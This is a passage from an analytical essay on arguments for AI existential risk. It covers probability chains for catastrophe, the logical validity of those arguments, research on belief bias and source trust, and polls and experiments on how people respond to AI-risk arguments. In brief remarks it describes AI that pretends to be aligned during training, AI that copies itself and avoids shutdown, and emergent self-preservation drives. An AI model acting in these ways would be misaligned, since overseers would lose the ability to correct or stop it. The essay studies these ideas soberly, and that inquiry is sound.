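| People see AI misbehave badly and shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
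| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms finds all three of Yudkowsky's errors in this estimate.

Harms first objects that the argument counts the same evidence twice. Bentham's Bulldog expects better alignment methods to work partly because reinforcement learning (training by reward) can shape an AI's drives. But that is also the main reason to think ordinary training will work, and the third stage matters only if ordinary training has failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This is a useful check, because anyone who finds 91% too high for alignment as a whole should lower at least one of the 70% figures. Lowering the second to 40% doubles the final risk, to 5.2%.

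The list also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. A person might use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage even if most systems are safe, or people might gradually lose control to AI that outcompetes them. Bentham's Bulldog does give human misuse a separate probability of 8%, so the 2.6% wasn't meant to cover everything. But the omissions show that a list of survival stories gives Dung's upper bound only if each story would prevent the catastrophe if it came true. Cappelen and colleagues meet this condition by definition, since in their alignment story AI doesn't destroy humanity. AI that is aligned in the ordinary sense could still do so if it obeyed someone who wanted that outcome.

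The third complaint concerns moderate probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog had defended the low total by saying that many of the steps are quite uncertain if we take "the outside view on each step". Harms replies with a different chain, in which humanity has to survive each of the next hundred years. If 99% seems a reasonable figure for any one year, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the risk of doom is 63%. With 99.9% for each year, the risk is under 10%. Reluctance to give high numbers therefore makes whichever outcome the chain leads to look unlikely, whether that is doom or survival.

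Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and replied that each figure already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Trump's first few victories made the later ones very likely, but even if AI is misaligned and nobody has had a warning, it doesn't seem certain that everyone will die. This is a good defence of the last stage, because whether AI could defeat humanity depends more on weapons, factories and defences than on why alignment failed. It is less convincing for the middle stages, because an AI that behaved well in training only because it was pretending would also be harder to fix with better methods and harder to catch before it did serious harm.

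Two people who both put the risk at 5% may disagree about every step, because different values for the components can give the same total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components. Its authors knew of no expert estimates for these, so they chose illustrative values that roughly match the total risk estimates of well-known people.

### Whether the standard argument is valid

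Products like these are a minimum only for valid arguments, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and humans would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So AI is an existential risk.

The second premise is Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. Müller and Cannon argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires general, human-like intelligence, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the argument is invalid. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, or that another argument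 for the conclusion may be sound.

A believer can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Carlsmith gives the example of a sophisticated AI programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win. An AI far better than people at achieving its aims could be hard to control, whether or not it could question them. Müller and Cannon think that if both premises use the same sense of "intelligence", at least one of them is false. The dispute is then about whether a premise is true rather than about the argument's form.

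Another gap in the standard argument is that even if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it doesn't follow that a superintelligent AI is likely to have a dangerous one. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that high intelligence and certain goals might tend to go together in practice. The argument therefore needs a further premise about the systems that people will actually build.

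Carlsmith's six premises fill that gap. They are claims about what will happen. Carlsmith defines the systems by what they can do, and says very little depends on the word "intelligence". If all six premises are true, there will be an existential catastrophe, because the last premise is that the disempowerment will be one. The two-premise argument in *AI Survival Stories* is also valid, by modus ponens. But adding a missing step as a premise doesn't by itself give a reason to believe it, so anyone who doubted the step will now doubt the premise.

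Chalmers once asked where to find the argument for "AGI ruin" (catastrophe from artificial general intelligence) with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* responds with five premises about AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people can. The first three describe what will happen by default, without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination:

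1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake.
2. They won't value it.
3. Developers will soon make them capable enough to do it.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, then given the first three premises, early systems of this kind will very likely kill everyone.
5. Breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

The fourth premise makes the argument valid, but the probability that everything goes wrong is a product of four probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no breakthrough comes in time, and that each of the three defaults then has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The product is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which few people would call "very likely". For it to reach 90%, each of the four probabilities has to be about 97%.

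According to the post, people who expect ruin base their view on many lines of evidence rather than a tidy deduction, and different people find different lines convincing. Such a person can reasonably give catastrophe a higher probability than the product of the probabilities of the argument's steps. But AI can't cause a catastrophe by 2070 unless someone has built an AI capable of causing one by then, so her credence in the catastrophe can't be higher than her credence in that step, however much other evidence she has.

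## How people judge arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve

Psychologists have studied how people respond to arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve. Some of these responses look like prejudice but are close to what a rational listener would do, even though few people work out probabilities when they hear an argument.

### Belief bias

Consider this argument:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
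2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
3. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In a world where some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe.

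Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used arguments like these to study *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. They told students at Plymouth Polytechnic to assume that the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who answered yes:

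| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

The students did respond to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones in every experiment. But when logic and belief conflicted, they answered correctly only 27%, 48% and 43% of the time in the three experiments.

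The students don't seem to have misunderstood the task. Most of them read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words, but 16 students in the second experiment saw the premises alone and showed the same bias. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that "yes" was correct only if the conclusion followed from the information given, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The effect also appears in a later paper, *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), in which 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

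Some of the Plymouth students thought aloud while they worked. They accepted 70% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions when they mentioned a premise before the conclusion, and 30% when they mentioned only the conclusion.

Belief bias is an error because the students were asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Someone who disbelieves the conclusion of a valid argument can reject a premise, as in a Moorean reply, but she should still admit that the argument is valid. She could infer that an argument was invalid if she knew that its premises were true and its conclusion false, but the students had no such knowledge about the price of addictive things. Accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true is even less excusable, and this is where belief had its largest effect.

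### Better reasoning or a higher standard

In the third experiment, students accepted 53% of valid arguments and 6% of invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, a gap of 47 percentage points. When the conclusion was believable, the gap was only 24 points. People seem to reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes several theories that would explain this. According to the selective scrutiny account, people accept arguments for believable conclusions without checking them and scrutinize only the others. According to mental-model theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and see whether the conclusion holds in it. They look for a counterexample, such as the world of expensive addictive cigarettes, only if they find the conclusion unbelievable.

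In 2010 the psychologists Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that people may reason no differently about conclusions they believe and conclusions they disbelieve. They used signal detection theory, which memory researchers use to separate how well people remember a word from how readily they say "yes, I've seen it". Applied to reasoning, the theory assumes that a person accepts an argument if it seems stronger to her than some threshold. Whether she believes the conclusion might change that threshold without changing her ability to tell good arguments from bad.

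The gap between the percentages of valid and invalid arguments a person accepts depends both on how well she tells them apart and on how readily she accepts arguments in general. Suppose the apparent strength of each kind follows a bell curve of the same width, with valid arguments one standard deviation stronger on average. If she accepts arguments that seem stronger than a threshold halfway between the two averages, she accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers her threshold by one standard deviation for believable conclusions, she accepts 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points. She then appears to reason worse about believable conclusions, although she distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases.

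Some of the difference in the 1983 data remains after this correction. In the third experiment, the corrected gap between valid and invalid arguments was about 1.6 standard deviations when the conclusion was unbelievable and 0.9 when it was believable, but that experiment had only 32 participants. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability had no general effect on how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though it may affect some people. On this evidence, people who disbelieve a conclusion are mostly stricter about accepting the argument, without being better at judging whether it is valid.

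Another possibility is that belief bias is an average over different strategies. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that some answers may come from logic and others from belief, and that the average looks like a bias because belief-based answers are more common. But people don't seem to stick to one strategy. In the third Plymouth experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Sixteen students accepted one of the arguments and 16 rejected it. Nine of those who accepted it also accepted the other, as did 8 of those who rejected it, so a student's answer to one argument barely predicted the answer to the other.

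Outside the laboratory, it can be sensible to hold arguments to a higher standard when their conclusions are hard to believe, because accepting a bad argument does less harm if its conclusion is true than if it is false. But it is a mistake to apply that higher standard when judging validity.

### Reasoning from uncertain premises

Suppose someone argues as follows: if the UK builds more nuclear power plants, the environment will be safer; the UK will build more; therefore, the environment will be safer. Many people say this conclusion doesn't follow, although the argument is valid. They may mean that they doubt the first premise. Psychologists who tell people to assume the premises treat that doubt as a logical error, but in ordinary life it is a good response to an argument.

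In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) let people doubt an argument's premises. They asked 46 students at the University of Saskatchewan how probable various statements about Canada's next ten years were. One argument had the premises that more people will use sunscreen and that, if they do, there will be fewer cases of skin cancer. Its conclusion was that there will be fewer cases. Half the students rated the statements in separate, shuffled lists. The others saw each argument's premises and conclusion together, under the headings "given" and "therefore".

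Under the sum rule, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion should not exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. Students who saw whole arguments kept to this limit 87% of the time, and those who saw shuffled lists did so 82% of the time. But the students were so uncertain about the premises that random answers would have kept to the limit almost 80% of the time. Seeing the whole argument raised performance from about 2.5 percentage points above chance to 9.

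The students did better with modus ponens, the form of the sunscreen argument. When they saw the whole argument, well over 80% of their answers satisfied the sum rule. About 75% also fell within the narrower range that the laws of probability allow if the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. But the students did equally well with the invalid form "if A, then B; B; so A". They may have read the conditionals as working in both directions, so that fewer cases of skin cancer would also suggest that more people had used sunscreen.

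The students did worse than chance by the stricter test on modus tollens, which reasons from the falsity of B to the falsity of A. This may be partly because they underrated negative statements. They gave events an average probability of 0.52 and the corresponding non-events 0.39, although the two should add up to 1. Evans and colleagues could not explain the rest of the poor performance. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* also tested both valid forms, and its participants respected the sum rule for modus ponens but not for modus tollens.

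Probabilities outside these limits are an error by the standards of probability theory, whatever the person thinks of the premises. The particular difficulty with modus tollens matters because doubters use this form when they reject a premise on the grounds that it leads to a false conclusion. People may be reasonably good at lowering their confidence in a conclusion when they doubt the premises, but much worse at lowering their confidence in the premises when they doubt the conclusion. The experiment also supports writing arguments out, since the students' probabilities were more consistent when they could see what was supposed to follow from what.

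### Judging evidence by its result

Disbelieving a conclusion can also affect how people rate the evidence for it. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reviews research on this, including an experiment that Michael Mahoney published in 1977. Mahoney sent experts in behaviour modification, a form of therapy based largely on rewards, versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. The experts rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own approach. They were also more likely to notice an accidental misprint in the manuscript if they disliked the results.

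In 1993 Jonathan Koehler tested for the same effect in people on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP). According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog summary of the research, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. Each evaluated an invented study in which one person tried to send information to another by telepathy. Versions of the study differed in the quality of their safeguards, such as proper randomisation and judges who didn't know the right answer, and in whether the result supported telepathy.

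Both sceptics and parapsychologists gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The effect was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant, and most of the people Koehler contacted never replied. Koehler also ran an experiment that gave participants weak or strong beliefs about invented issues before showing them evidence. Participants with strong beliefs showed a greater preference for studies that agreed with them. This result is useful because Koehler controlled what the participants believed, whereas sceptics and parapsychologists differ in many ways besides their beliefs.

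MacCoun points out that judging evidence this way is sometimes defensible. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw. If it is sound, it gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and if it is flawed, either result is equally likely. A sceptic who gives telepathy a 1% chance reads that the study found telepathy. For her, the probability of that result from a sound study is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. The probability of a flaw is now:

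(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.108) = 0.54

If the study had found no telepathy, the probability of a flaw would have fallen to 12%. Someone who is 99% sure that telepathy exists should make the opposite judgments. So two rational people can read the same report and disagree about how good the study probably was.

Both readers should still revise their beliefs in the same direction. A positive result has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if telepathy is real and 0.18 if it isn't, so both should multiply their odds on telepathy by about 4.6. The sceptic goes from 1% to about 4%, even though she now thinks the study was probably flawed. An equally good study with a negative result should bring her back to 1%.

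In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half of the participants, the researchers swapped which method produced which result. Participants criticised whichever method had produced the result they disliked. After reading both studies, each side held its original view more strongly.

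Their distrust of unwelcome findings could have been reasonable, but hardening their views was not, because they used their beliefs to dismiss half the evidence and then counted the other half as new support for those beliefs. Such polarisation seems fairly rare.

People may also rate evidence by what they *want* to be true, which has no such defence. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, that tried to separate the influence of preferences from that of prior beliefs. Some participants judged the quality of politically relevant research before learning its results, and their ratings served as an impartial benchmark. Among those who knew the results, political preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the ratings. A listener who finds fault with an argument for an alarming conclusion may therefore be responding to how unlikely she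 finds the conclusion, to her wish that it be false, or to both.

### What an unlikely claim does to trust in the speaker

Listeners often rely on the person making an argument for premises they can't check. If a stranger tells you the Earth is flat, you are likely to think less of the stranger without changing your mind about the Earth's shape.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a simple model of this by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A reliable speaker always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. If a listener's credence that the speaker is reliable is r, and her credence in the claim is p, then after hearing the speaker assert it she should trust the speaker to this degree:

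P(reliable | claim) = rp / (rp + ½(1 − r))

Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the speaker is reliable:

| Credence in the claim before | Trust in the speaker after | Credence in the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A listener's trust in a speaker falls whenever the speaker makes a claim the listener thought less likely than not. But the listener also becomes more confident in the claim, so someone who loses trust without becoming any more confident in the claim is making a mistake. A different model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, also allows for speakers who are wrong more often than chance. If such a speaker makes a claim, a listener should become *less* confident in it.

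Collins and colleagues asked 99 participants, mostly recruited through Lund University mailing lists, to rate claims from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made them. For example, a nurse or a drug addict might recommend valium for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised belief by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72. The fall fits Olsson and Angere's model better than one in which unreliable sources answer as if by tossing a coin, since such answers should have no effect on belief.

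Another 131 people rated the speaker instead. Their trust rose by 0.45 points after an expected claim, such as a recommendation to drink plenty of fluids, and fell by 1.12 after an unexpected one. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, expected claims again raised trust, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by 0.2, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether there was any effect. *Whom to trust?* cites this work as finding that implausible messages reduce credibility, which is true of the first experiment but not clearly of the second.

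The last experiment measured trust indirectly. Its 416 participants read that a speaker had made one claim and then a second, unrelated one, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the second claim more convincing when the first was expected than when it was unexpected, by 0.64 points out of 10. The comparison with people who saw no first claim was inconclusive, so it is uncertain how much of the difference came from expected claims raising trust and how much from unexpected claims lowering it.

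The claims in these experiments were only mildly surprising. Participants in the first experiment rated the unexpected ones about 3 out of 10 on average before learning who had made them. Most people find the idea of self-copying machines much stranger than that. The model predicts a larger loss of trust for stranger claims, but these experiments didn't test that.

It is reasonable to trust a speaker less after a surprising claim if the listener has to take the speaker's word for it, but this is dangerous for groups that disagree. If each side treats the other's claims as signs of unreliability, it will learn little from them, and if it treats them as evidence for the opposite, the two sides will move further apart. A surprising claim alone doesn't justify treating it as evidence for the opposite, because the listener would also need evidence that the speaker tends to be wrong.

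### How far a message can move people

Asking people for a large change of opinion might shift their views more than asking for a small one, or it might not shift them at all. In a 1966 experiment, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave each person an essay recommending a certain amount of sleep a night, from eight hours down to none. Most readers started out believing they needed about eight hours. Some were told that a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist had written the essay, and others that the director of a YMCA had.

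As the recommendation became more extreme, opinions at first moved further, then less far. The YMCA director had the most influence when recommending three hours of sleep, while the Nobel laureate's influence kept growing down to one hour and fell only when the essay recommended no sleep. *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change* (Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith, 1963) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on opinions of poetry. Larger disagreements changed opinions more when the critic was highly credible, but moderate disagreements changed them most when the critic was less credible.

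Aronson and colleagues explained the pattern by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A reader who disagrees with an expert can relieve it by changing her mind or by deciding that the expert is no good, and the second is easier when the claim is wild and the expert is obscure. But a reader who felt no discomfort could behave in the same way. Suppose her average estimate is seven hours, and she thinks a reliable author would know the right number while an unreliable one would pick any whole number from 0 to 9 at random. She starts with 90% trust in one author and 50% in another:

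| Hours recommended | Her credence that this is right | Trust after, and change in her estimate (90% author) | Trust after, and change in her estimate (50% author) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90%, 1.8 hours | 50%, 1.0 hour |
| 3 | 2% | 64%, 2.6 hours | 17%, 0.7 hours |
| 1 | 0.2% | 15%, 0.9 hours | 2%, 0.1 hours |

Each change equals the difference between seven hours and the recommendation, multiplied by her remaining trust in the author. The difference grows as the claim becomes more extreme, but eventually trust falls faster, and this happens sooner for the less credible author. Resisting an extreme claim is therefore not in itself a sign of prejudice.

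The decline doesn't appear in every experiment. In some, opinions moved a constant fraction of the distance towards the source's position, whoever the source was. That would be reasonable for a reader whose trust in the source didn't depend on the claim, for instance because she had good independent evidence of the source's accuracy.

The recommendation that moves a listener furthest can also reduce her trust in the speaker. In the table, the trusted author moves the reader furthest by recommending three hours, but her trust then falls from 90% to 64%. Recommending five hours leaves her trust unchanged, so an author who wants her to accept a second claim may do better to start with five. Ricón's advice to argue first for a modest conclusion and leave the size of the risk for later has the same advantage.

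## Experiments and surveys on arguments for AI risk

Experiments on sleep, telepathy and cigarettes may be a poor guide to how people respond to arguments for AI catastrophe. A few researchers have studied those responses directly. Some gave people an argument and asked for their opinion before and after, while others took people who already disagreed and tried to find out why.

### Polls of the American public

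AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

The initial estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

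The arguments came from the group's own list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. None of them mentions nanotechnology or recursive self-improvement by name. They fared roughly as follows:

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that others find catastrophic. AI may speed up and spread other dangerous technologies. Events may move too fast for people to control. |
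| In between | AI may dominate us as we dominate other species. Competent AI agents may have goals that conflict with human welfare. People may hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better. |
| Raised them least | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside. AI will intensify harmful competition. AI's effects will be very large, and large effects bring large risks. |
| Worst of all | Experts give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability. |

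The arguments that did best are about familiar human problems getting out of control, which fits Ricón's advice to start from what people already accept. But if the 500 people were evenly divided among the arguments, only about 45 read each one, and about 16 of those changed their estimate. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful statistical analysis.

The poll also presented a control argument as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, though its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Two of the real arguments raised estimates less than the control did, and only two were rated more compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have found the control a compelling argument that AI will make music. If so, the compellingness ratings measured something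 other than support for the conclusion.

The argument from expert opinion did poorly even though its premise is the easiest to check. Another commenter noticed that the argument put the experts' figure at around 5% or less, so a reader who started at 11% and trusts the experts should lower her estimate. She may have found the premise credible, but it supported a weaker conclusion than the one she already held.

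Counterarguments had a large effect. In AI Impacts' first poll, a short list of them followed each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. For example, people who read that AI may dominate us as we dominate other animals also read, with no reply, that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them. Someone whose first estimate already reflected a vague version of the argument would have learned mainly that there are objections to it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose overall.

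The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower first estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, but this may only be because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. An average rise of 1.3% is therefore weak evidence that the arguments changed anybody's mind.

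*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to political action. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests three reasons why existential risk did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers remote from their own experience, such as swarms of nanomachines.

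People who avoid thoughts of death would be reacting to the conclusion, while people who misjudge exponential growth would find a premise about rapid progress harder to accept. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also can't show that people disbelieved the message, since a parent might accept that AI could end humanity and still be more willing to campaign about her child's chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

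### A talk and a reading packet

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's opinions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, which lasted about an hour. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

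About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one, and the average rose from about 50% to 57%.

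The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

| Heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Reasonable listeners would show this pattern, since an argument they have already considered gives them no new reason to change their minds. Newcomers may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

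This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so few of them can have found the conclusion incredible. Their median estimate beforehand was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. The event shows that an hour of argument can move people who already take an extreme conclusion seriously, but Ricón was worried about people who don't. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, although Kestin and Soares state most of the study's other limits plainly.

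In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions of it. They found little or no effect among paid participants recruited online in the United States. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society from AI.

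After reading, the 97 people in that group had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors (likelihood ratios in favour of a change) of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more convinced that humans might lose control of AI, the claim closest to existential catastrophe.

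The study's design could explain that difference. The question about society was worded the same before and after the reading, but the questions about safety testing and loss of control were not, so the change in wording could have produced a shift or hidden one. The analysis also didn't compare these readers with people who had read something else.

### AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 replies. Two thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

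In this group, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Those who agreed with both accept something close to Ricón's modest conclusion but reject the stronger claims they have heard.

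Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Yet 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many evidently accept a version of this premise without knowing the term.

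Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The data don't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject. Some of the correlations are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

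Field also tested whether reading an argument would help. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that mostly concerns other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a news article from *WIRED* that doesn't mention existential risk, for comparison

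The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the four passages changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

Some of the experts explained what they disliked about the passage they had read. One objected to a particular step, extrapolating from a graph, because any trend can level off. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." That comment could come from someone who had looked for evidence and found none, or from someone who disliked the passage's conclusion.

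### Two months of argument between forecasters

An hour's talk or a short passage may be too little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer discussion between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran it in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI.

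This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates.

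The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that leaves the world with fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently controls billions of people wouldn't count, although it would in Carlsmith's argument.

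The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

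Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because by the end each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise a view without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But anyone who thinks the sceptics just hadn't heard the arguments has to explain why 80 hours made so little difference.

Disagreement about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement about AI risk. The best crux, the question whose answer was expected to narrow the disagreement most, was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical sceptic's and a typical concerned person's risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that would come from concerned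 people lowering their estimates if the evaluators didn't find these abilities. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if the evaluators did find them, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried.

The two groups also agreed about a premise that many arguments for AI risk depend on. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the gap:

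- **Speed.** The concerned group expected AI to go quickly from matching people at most tasks to far surpassing them at all of them. The sceptics expected the remaining tasks, robotics and adoption by businesses to take much longer. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.
- **Goals.** Concerned participants thought that a very capable AI would probably develop goals that conflict with human survival. Sceptics thought such goals possible but saw no good reason to expect them more than others.
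- **Killing everyone.** Sceptics thought this would stay difficult even for advanced AI, because people live in so many places and conditions.
- **Society's response.** Sceptics had more confidence that people would notice the danger and deal with it.

A more general difference lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. If AI safety experts agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would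 change their minds.

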